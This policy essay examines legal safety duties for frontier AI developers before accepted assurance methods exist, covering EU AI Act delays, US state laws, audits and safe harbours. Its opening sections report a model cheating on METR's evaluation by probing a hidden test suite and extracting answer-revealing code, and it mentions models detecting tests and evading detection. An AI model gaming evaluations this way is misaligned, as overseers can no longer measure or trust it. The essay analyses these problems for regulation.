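# Safety duties for AI developers before accepted methods exist: waivers, penalties, safe harbours and phased deadlines

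## What it means to owe a safety duty that no accepted method can meet

A safety-assurance duty is a legal duty to show, not just assert, that a system is acceptably safe. Carmakers and drug companies have owed such duties for decades, and they meet them with tests that their regulators recognise. A few jurisdictions have begun to write safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold for who counts). But nobody has yet agreed on a test, standard or form of argument that would settle whether one of these models is safe enough. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what to require in the meantime, and their options include waivers, penalties, legal protection for careful firms, and phased deadlines.

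An evaluation from June 2026 gives an idea of how far the methods fall short. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure does not describe how long the model can keep running.

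GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR tested it. It packed exploits into interim submissions to learn about a hidden test suite, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. Scoring the cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (the upper end is more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR called none of the three estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the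 result to a bathroom scale that adds a few thousand pounds for a pair of boots, which would be a reason to doubt the scale.

METR did judge that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement seems reasonable and informed, but a regulator who had to decide whether OpenAI had met a legal duty could not have decided this from the test alone. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions in response, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

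METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measurement is still a problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

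All of this concerns capability, and safety is harder to show. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that proof that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment lets harm follow. A developer claiming safety has to answer all three questions for every kind of user and setting the claim covers. Good behaviour is also ambiguous evidence. METR took some comfort from how overt GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was, since a developer that catches and reports such faults would probably catch more serious ones too. But METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

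### Duties, and the devices that soften them

An imaginary law helps to keep the terms apart. Suppose a legislature fears that AI models could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen.

A legislature could impose an outcome duty, which requires the developer to reach a stated result by any means. For example, the law might allow no more than one in a thousand dangerous requests to get a useful answer. The legislature could instead impose a process duty, which requires the developer to carry out stated steps whatever the results. For example, the law might require outside biologists to test the model for thirty days and the company to publish what they find. If the legislature deliberately sets an outcome that no existing safeguard can achieve, such as a limit of one in a million by 2032, it has written a technology-forcing standard.

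Real statutes mix these types of duty. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", a phrase that *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) quotes in a critique of current testing. This is an outcome duty, but it sets no numerical threshold. The Act also requires providers of certain general-purpose models to run evaluations, which is a process duty.

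An accepted method is a test, standard or form of argument that the regulator agrees is enough to show compliance, such as the 35-mile-an-hour crash test in American vehicle rules. A developer can satisfy a process duty without an accepted method for showing safety, since anyone can check whether thirty days of testing took place. But if an outcome duty has no accepted method, the developer cannot know whether it has complied and the regulator cannot prove a breach.

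Lawmakers can respond to this situation in several ways. Under a waiver, the regulator suspends or reduces the duty for a time, usually because nobody can yet meet it. For example, the developer may release its model for eighteen months while research on better safeguards continues. A shortfall charge puts a set price on the unmet part of the duty. If the limit is one in a thousand, a developer whose model answers five dangerous requests in a thousand pays for the four above the limit and stays on the market. A safe harbour protects a firm that has followed a stated practice, even if harm follows. If the developer ran the recognised tests and a user got dangerous help anyway, the developer owes no damages. An affirmative defence is weaker than a safe harbour because the developer must prove in court that it followed the practice, and success may only limit the claim. A phased obligation takes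 effect in parts, on different dates. For example, the developer might need a published safety plan from next January, outside testing a year later, and compliance with the one-in-a-thousand limit two years after that.

### Why no method is accepted for frontier models

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI differs from cars and medicines, which politicians often cite as models for regulating it. The paper argues that a safety test has regulatory value only when a causal theory connects the cases tested to the cases not tested. Crash tests have such a theory: force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30, where the deceleration and hence the force are smaller. One test therefore covers an unlimited number of untested crashes. Drug trials have a looser theory. Pharmacology gives reasons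 to think that body weight affects how a dose works, so researchers know to recruit patients of different weights, and the results apply to later patients of similar weight.

Deep learning, the technique behind all current frontier models, has no theory of this kind. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights to exploit whatever correlations in the data are useful. Nobody can list the features the finished model relies on, so a regulator does not know which test cases would be representative.

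Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a talking toy for children. The regulator writes a benchmark, a fixed set of dangerous and innocent test requests. Every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", and no innocent one does. A model that has learned only to refuse sentences containing "help" gets a perfect score, but then answers a child who asks it to "provide instructions for building a bomb". A larger benchmark would remove this particular flaw, but developers revise their models until they pass, which tends to fit the models to the benchmark's quirks. Developers can't readily use mathematical proof instead, because even proving that a language model will begin every sentence with a capital letter, for every possible input, is an NP-complete problem, one of a class for which no efficient general solution is known.

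Testing can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate without a causal theory if the test cases are drawn at random from the model's actual future use. *Beyond Benchmarks* therefore goes too far in holding that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. A model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure, and that chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. If 300,000 such trials produce no failure, they support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 100,000.

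This is of limited help for frontier models. A service that handles a hundred million requests a day could fail a thousand times daily at that rate. The gravest harms are also far too rare to sample. In a sketch of what a developer might have to show, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Use also changes, because attackers search for inputs that make the model fail, and new tools and customers change what it encounters. The thesis therefore holds only in a narrower form, that tests can put a bound on ordinary errors in familiar use but not on catastrophic errors in unfamiliar use.

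*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest review of the evidence, supports the same conclusion. It drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and made no policy recommendations. It describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. Many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model find the right answer by a shortcut. Good scores are also a poor guide to how a model will behave. In one study the report cites, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark results stayed close to those of more reliable models.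 Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Test format also affects measured safety, by about 5 to 20 percentage points according to *Safety Under Scaffolding*. A developer that has to reach a pass mark could raise its score by that much through its choice of format.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. They also caution that the risk is not necessarily low when a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) finds nothing. Overall, they judge that computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical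 industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds.

The word "yet" marks a difference between the two works. Stanovsky and colleagues think advance assurance is scientifically impossible for current deep learning, and they want regulators to require human oversight of every high-risk use and warning labels on the rest. Bengio and colleagues describe an immature science that may improve, in which case more time and funding might lead to better methods. But if Stanovsky and colleagues are right, a duty deferred until a method exists may be deferred indefinitely.

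### Missing methods, missing standards, missing assessors

People who say that "the methods aren't ready" may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes no method exists. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They regard the upper two levels as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Better access alone would not close the gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI speeds up research inside the company, not safety, but its skilled assessors had deep access and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.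 Developing a missing method takes research, and nobody can promise when that research will produce results. AI models do not yet seem able to do it themselves. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

In other cases a method exists but no standard endorses it. Developers already run tests for dangerous capabilities, and Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that such tests were plausibly adequate for that year's systems. But there was no agreement on what result would suffice, and experts disagreed about how much assurance the techniques gave. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues still described the standards for outside assessment as nascent, with most evaluations conducted under one-off confidential contracts. To fill this gap, a regulator or standards body has to choose a test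 and a pass mark. The best-known example is Europe's wait for the technical standards meant to support its AI Act.

A standard can also exist when too few people are qualified to apply it. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent tasks. They propose an accreditation scheme and a safe harbour that would protect good-faith auditors and safety researchers, but not developers. Regulators are also short of staff who can review a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Training and pay can fix this, but slowly.

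The distinction matters because a legal device that suits one shortage can work badly for another. A waiver that lapses when a standards body publishes its standard has a natural end if the body is merely slow, but could run for decades if there is nothing sound to standardise. A shortfall charge gives a developer a reason to fund research into a missing method, but does much less to speed up a standards committee whose votes the developer does not control. A safe harbour has little to offer until someone has recognised a practice as good. The shortages are also easy to confuse from outside, since a committee that has published nothing may be slow or may have no method worth endorsing.

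### Five views and what divides them

Bengio and colleagues say lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. Five responses recur in the debate. The first is to postpone safety duties until standards exist, so that firms know what compliance means. The second is to impose process duties now, mainly published safety plans and outside checks, because developers can already carry these out. The third is to protect developers from liability if they follow recognised practice. The fourth, known as technology-forcing law, is to demand more than present methods can deliver and charge developers for the shortfall. The fifth and strictest is to forbid release until the developer has shown that its model is safe.

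These positions rest partly on values, such as how much risk a society should bear for the sake of new technology, and partly on three questions of fact. The first is whether a binding duty leads firms to pay for inventing the missing method. Those who would charge or forbid need this to happen at least some of the time, and those who would postpone doubt that it does. The second is whether safe harbours raise developers' effort by giving them a definite practice to follow, or lower it by removing any reason to do more than the practice requires. The third is whether firms use the extra time to prepare when a legislature phases in a deadline or moves it back, or learn to expect another extension.

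## The case for postponing duties until standards exist

When no accepted method exists for meeting a safety duty, the most direct response is to postpone the duty until one does. Many European business groups take this position, and the EU partly adopted it in July 2026 when it delayed the core of its AI Act.

The Act classes software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, so a firm that sells it must make it accurate to an "appropriate" level. Suppose one firm spends a year testing its software on past applications, while a competitor tests nothing. If no standard defines the appropriate level, the careful firm can't tell whether it has done enough, and it risks the same maximum fine as its competitor (€15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher). It would probably do better in a dispute, since it has some evidence to show, but it has to pay for the testing now without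 knowing which tests a regulator will care about later.

A vague duty also favours large companies, because working out what the law means costs a firm of twenty people nearly as much as a firm of twenty thousand. In the European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Niestadt (2026) reports that smaller firms asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for tools and guidance rather than changes to the law. When the Commission first proposed the AI Act, it estimated that compliance would cost each company at most €10,000. It has since conceded that several of its cost estimates may have been too low.

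Enforcement is the other worry, because national authorities in 27 member states share the job of applying the high-risk rules. Without a common benchmark, a Spanish authority could fine a firm for software that an Irish authority had accepted, and neither would clearly be wrong. An authority might also decide what "appropriate" means only after something has gone wrong. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the duties, cite the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" as a reason to have standards and guidance ready on time.

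### How the AI Act connects duties to standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are short and general. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission asks Europe's standards organisations for a standard, which their expert committees draft. If the result is satisfactory, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

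A firm that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The seller of hiring software would run the standard's accuracy tests and record the results, and would not have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

Firms can show compliance without using the standard, but then they have to make the whole case themselves. If the standards organisations refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as the standard. A firm that doesn't follow these specifications has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

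A missing standard can keep some physical products off the EU market. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, and if no approved assessor is available, it can't lawfully sell the product, however safe it is. The argument for delay is strongest here, because the manufacturer can't solve the problem by taking more care or getting better legal advice.

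This was a real prospect. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the delay, reported that member states were late in designating their national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. Harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements were missing, as were guidance and compliance tools. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, less than nine months before the first high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Niestadt's briefing describes much the same gaps in March 2026. Common specifications, the fallback for missing standards, were also late, according to the recitals to the adopted law.

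Europe lacked standards and assessors, but the committees' lateness alone does not show whether Europe also lacked methods. The standards were still unfinished when the delay became law. The law firm Cooley describes the extra time as a chance to complete them, in an overview written after the law was published in July 2026.

### A trigger or a fixed date

In November 2025, the Commission proposed an "omnibus", a law that amends several others at once. The high-risk duties would have begun 6 or 12 months after the Commission formally decided that adequate support for compliance was available, depending on the type of system, with a backstop date in case the decision never came. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the requirement for a decision and kept only the dates.

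| Type of system | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | 2 August 2028 |

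The adopted dates are the backstops from the proposal, so the trigger could only have made the duties start earlier. For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that support was ready, the duties on hiring software would have begun on 1 April 2027, eight months earlier than they now will. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for stand-alone systems, because the backstop would have come first.

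Neither design really postpones duties until standards exist, since a law that did so would have no backstop. According to Niestadt, some business groups wanted something closer to such a law. SMEunited, which represents small firms, argued that the start of the duties should depend on harmonised standards and official guidance. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA asked for the duties to begin a year after the standards were in place.

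The final text does not explicitly say why lawmakers dropped the trigger, but the recitals mention legal certainty and the need to avoid further delay. The member states' views are clearer in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working paper from the negotiations. Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark also wanted definite deadlines, and asked for guidance on the high-risk requirements at least six months before they applied. By the spring, Parliament and the Council had both rejected the conditional mechanism (A&O Shearman, 2026). The responsible parliamentary committees voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions.

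A movable date was understandably unpopular. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's summary for clients, says this approach prevents a gap in which firms have to comply before technical standards exist. But it also says that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would decide, and it advises clients to keep preparing. A firm could have learned that its duties would begin in six months, which is not long to redesign a product.

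The trigger would also have left room for legal disputes. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, another law firm's analysis, predicted arguments over what had to be in place before the Commission could make its decision, and over what would follow if the standards covered only some of the requirements. For example, if a standard for record-keeping was finished but the one for accuracy was not, the Commission might still have called this adequate, and a firm fined over accuracy would have had good reason to challenge the decision.

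The two designs also give different people control over the timetable. Under the trigger, the Commission could have chosen any start date up to the backstop. It would have had considerable freedom, because the "adequate measures" could include its own guidelines and common specifications as well as standards. It could have written these measures itself and then certified them as adequate. The standards committees would also have had some influence, since slow drafting would have delayed the decision. Companies send experts to those committees, so some of the firms facing the duty would have influenced when it began.

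A fixed date takes this power away from the Commission and the committees. Only a new law can move it, as the Omnibus moved the earlier date. The duties will therefore start on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, and all the original complaints would then return. Lawmakers told the Commission in the recitals to have support in place "in due time", but recitals do not bind as the articles do, and the law sets no penalty for lateness. The articles do set a few deadlines. For example, the Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring systems after sale, which leaves sellers of stand-alone systems three months to use it before their duties start. Denmark had wanted six months' notice for guidance on the high-risk requirements.

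Industry disagreed about which design was better. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the same fixed dates that became law. SMEunited wanted the link to standards. One plausible reason is that a large company mostly needs a date to plan around and has the resources to work out its own route to compliance, while a small one needs the standard itself. This would fit the claim that vague duties favour firms with large legal departments. But Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent some very large companies, also wanted the link, so the split was not simply between large firms and small ones.

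Postponement also caused some uncertainty, because for eight months firms had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move but might not. Finland warned in the February consultation that companies needed to know the rules well before August. The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun. A later section examines whether firms use such extra time to prepare.

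### The cost of the delay to everyone else

The strongest official objection came from the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to Kennedys, they accepted in their Joint Opinion 1/2026 of 20 January that the shortage of standards and supervisors was a reason for some delay. But they warned that delay could weaken the protection of fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly, and could leave high-risk systems on the market for a long period without effective safeguards. They also thought that making the dates depend on a decision would undermine legal certainty. They invited lawmakers to keep the existing timetable for some duties, such as transparency.

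They were also concerned about how the delay combines with the Act's treatment of older products. The high-risk rules apply to a system that was already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model, so a seller that has lawfully sold one copy can go on selling identical ones. Suppose that the hiring software first goes on sale in November 2027. The firm can keep selling it through 2028 and beyond without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it leaves the design alone. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

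The delay could last much longer than sixteen months for these products. Under the original timetable, stand-alone systems launched after 2 August 2026 would have had to comply from the start. Now every such system launched before December 2027 can qualify for the exemption, so sellers have a reason to launch before then. Vendors update software often, which may bring many products back under the rules fairly soon, depending largely on which updates the authorities treat as significant.

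Civil society groups also objected to the delay. Niestadt reports that NGOs and members of the public disputed the need for it when the Commission asked for evidence. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about it, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical, so no such assessment compared these savings with the harm that might occur during the delay.

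In its proposal, two months before the joint opinion, the European Commission said it did not expect the changes to alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they left the scope of the regulated systems and the substantive requirements as they were. This is a weak answer to an objection about timing. If a biased system rejects a job applicant in early 2027, it does not help her that an unchanged requirement to examine the system's data for bias will apply from December. She would have to rely on existing discrimination and data protection law.

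A better reply is that the requirements would have protected few people in 2026 anyway. Lawmakers came close to this argument in the recitals, which describe the missing standards and authorities as a threat to applying the duties effectively. A country gives up less by delaying a rule if it has not yet appointed the authority that would enforce it. The argument is fairly convincing for countries that had no authority, but less so for those that did. It also doesn't account for firms that would have complied without an inspection.

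Parliament and the Council partly addressed the objection. They set fixed dates, which answered the complaint about movable ones. They also kept the separate duties to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes, which have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. But they postponed the transparency requirements specific to high-risk systems along with the other high-risk requirements.

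### How much the argument justifies

The case for waiting is much better for some of the Act's requirements than for others. It holds for accuracy and robustness, which are outcome duties with no set level. It is weaker for record-keeping and technical documentation, which are closer to process duties. The seller of hiring software can build in a log of the system's decisions without waiting for a European standard on logs. Some of these duties also use vague terms. The Act's rules on risk management, for instance, require the remaining risk to be "acceptable", and a standard could help a firm judge that. But the argument supports delaying only some duties, or enforcing them gently at first, and the EU delayed the whole block. The data protection authorities' suggestion of keeping some duties on the old timetable fits the argument better.

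Even when a standard exists, the committee that agreed on its steps, such as which tests to run and what to write down, may not know whether a system that passes is safe. A firm that follows those steps still gets a presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited the standard. If Stanovsky and colleagues are right that tests of deep-learning systems reveal little about untested cases, waiting for standards would give firms legal certainty but give the public little assurance that the systems are safe.

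Lawmakers were willing to impose a duty without a standard when they cared enough about the harm. From 2 December 2026, the law that postponed the high-risk duties also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably be made to produce such material, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. The recitals suggest measures such as filtering, cleaning the training data and training models to refuse, and make adequacy depend partly on the state of the art. This guidance is useful but doesn't specify how often a safeguard may fail. Providers have just over four months from the law's entry into force to work that out, and the ban will apply whether or not a harmonised standard exists by then.

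The duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones aimed at frontier developers, were not postponed. They have applied since August 2025, and Cooley confirms that the EU AI Office's enforcement powers still begin on 2 August 2026. Because the standards are late, a company selling hiring software has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements, but the developer of the model it is built on already has legal duties. These are largely duties to document, evaluate and report. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, although it gives them no presumption of conformity.

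## The case for requiring published plans and outside checks now

A legislature that doesn't know how to show that a model is safe can still make each developer explain its own method. American states have done this by requiring developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing the most serious risks, follow it and report the results. Some versions also require an outsider to check the work. These are process duties, so a developer can comply before a standard exists.

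Supporters also hope the duties will help produce the missing standard. Suppose four developers must each assess whether their model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Two hire outside biologists, one relies on multiple-choice questions, and one does almost nothing. If all four have to publish their methods, a regulator can compare them and see which missed a danger that later came to light. After a few years, the regulator may know enough to prescribe a test.

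### Three state laws and a European code

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

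The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models the company uses internally. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of this. For example, the developer must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before a release, but it decides for itself what is adequate.

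New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the amended law closely follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

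New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. In the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the large developers pay for, can write rules to implement the Act and require further disclosures. The law could therefore become stricter over time as the office learns what information is useful.

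Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. California and New York had considered compulsory outside review, but legislators removed it from both bills before they became law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of these laws. Industry opposition does not fully explain the difference, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The Daily Herald, a local newspaper, reports that the House vote was unanimous and only five state senators voted against the bill.

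The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, is voluntary. It sets out how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act, and the fines are for breaching the Act.

| Instrument | Main duty | Who judges whether the plan is good enough | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer. The Attorney General can sue over a missing, misleading or broken plan | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
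| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, "in detail" | The developer, subject to any rules the new office writes | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same as California, with a yearly outside audit | The developer. The auditor judges whether it complied | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
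| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, usually with outside evaluators | The European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

Under the state laws, regulators will probably learn less from accidents than supporters hope. Most kinds of event that count as a "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Near misses would usually go unreported. The summaries of risk from internal use that developers normally send every three months may be more informative, but the states keep them confidential, so other developers and outside researchers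 can't learn from them directly.

### "Appropriate" and "adequate" in the European code

The European code is more demanding than the state laws, and it has to deal more directly with immature methods. It usually does this by qualifying a duty with an adjective such as "appropriate". Kodama and Chen (2026) quote the main provisions in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies. Developers must put in place "appropriate security mitigations" to meet a security goal that they define themselves, but which must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. "Adequately qualified" independent evaluators must test new models, and the developer must give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". The AI Act itself requires evaluation with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", although few such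 protocols exist.

These words let the duty become stricter as the science improves without anyone amending the text, but they also leave the developer unsure what the duty requires. Where the code does give a number, it is for the effort that goes into testing, not the result. For example, it recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release, but does not specify how often the model may fail.

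The code also excuses developers from outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or, according to CSIS, if they cannot find suitable experts. The second exception is a sensible response to a shortage of assessors, but it could weaken the incentive to end the shortage, since a developer that finds nobody suitable saves the cost of an evaluation. Even with these exceptions, companies complained that the requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

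OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta has not. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its measures with the code's and explains how its own satisfy the law. Kodama and Chen quote a warning that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

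The voluntary code has therefore become the standard for judging even a company that rejected it, which makes it the closest thing to an accepted method in any of the four regimes. But the AI Office can still decide that a signatory's testing was inadequate.

### Auditing before anyone has settled how

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, although Brundage and colleagues described the standards for auditing AI developers as still nascent at the end of 2025. The state can do this because the auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Senate sent to the House, calls for an "independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements, including that the developer follow its own framework.

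If the framework promises that outside biologists will test each model for thirty days, the auditor can inspect the contracts, the dates and the biologists' report, and check whether anyone read the report before the release. The auditor doesn't need a theory of how the model will behave in untested cases to do this. Similarly, accountants can check a company's accounts against accounting rules without saying whether its shares are a good investment.

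The bill also regulates the auditor instead of the audit method. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be read on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must explain the auditor's methodology, list any material deviations from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has thirty days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Other auditors can therefore see how the first audits were done, and a common practice may develop.

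The bill refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" for their method. Financial auditors have standards of that name, but frontier-safety auditors haven't yet agreed on any. The early audits will probably combine general auditing rules with whatever each firm thinks sensible. If a framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor has almost nothing to check the developer's testing against. Unlike the European code, the audit clause has no exception for a developer that can't find a qualified auditor. The 2028 start date allows about eighteen months from the law's signature for enough firms to enter the field.

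AB 1405, a bill that California legislators introduced in 2025, would create a public register where AI auditors would enrol with the state, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. The register would help developers find auditors and make it easier to identify bad ones. The bill addresses the shortage of trustworthy assessors, but it would not establish what a sound audit of a frontier model contains.

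### Complying with a weak plan

The main objection to all of these laws is that a developer can comply by following a weak plan. Two companies might each have a model that gives useful answers to five in a thousand dangerous requests about pathogens. The first company promises in its framework not to release a model that answers more than one in a thousand. The second promises that senior staff will consider the test results. Both release their models, which pose the same danger to the public. The first company has broken its framework and could owe a million dollars, while the second has complied as long as its senior staff considered the results.

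This gives developers a reason to promise less. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar problem in regulating companies that use AI. A company that monitors carefully produces the evidence a regulator needs to hold it liable, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim that it did not know. The state laws also allow a developer to weaken an existing framework. It has to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, but nobody has to accept the justification.

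The laws contain some safeguards. All three states prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation. New York dropped its whistleblower protections during the amendments. These provisions make it harder to lie about a plan, but they do not help when a developer openly publishes a poor one. New York's requirement that plans be detailed might help, because the Attorney General could argue that a plan with no specifics does not comply.

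Supporters can reply that publication puts pressure on the weakest companies, since customers, journalists and legislators can compare them. The evidence so far is mixed. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. That comparison was possible because companies had published something, but several years of voluntary publication had not brought the other four up to the same level. The index predates enforcement of the state laws, so it can't show whether binding promises work better.

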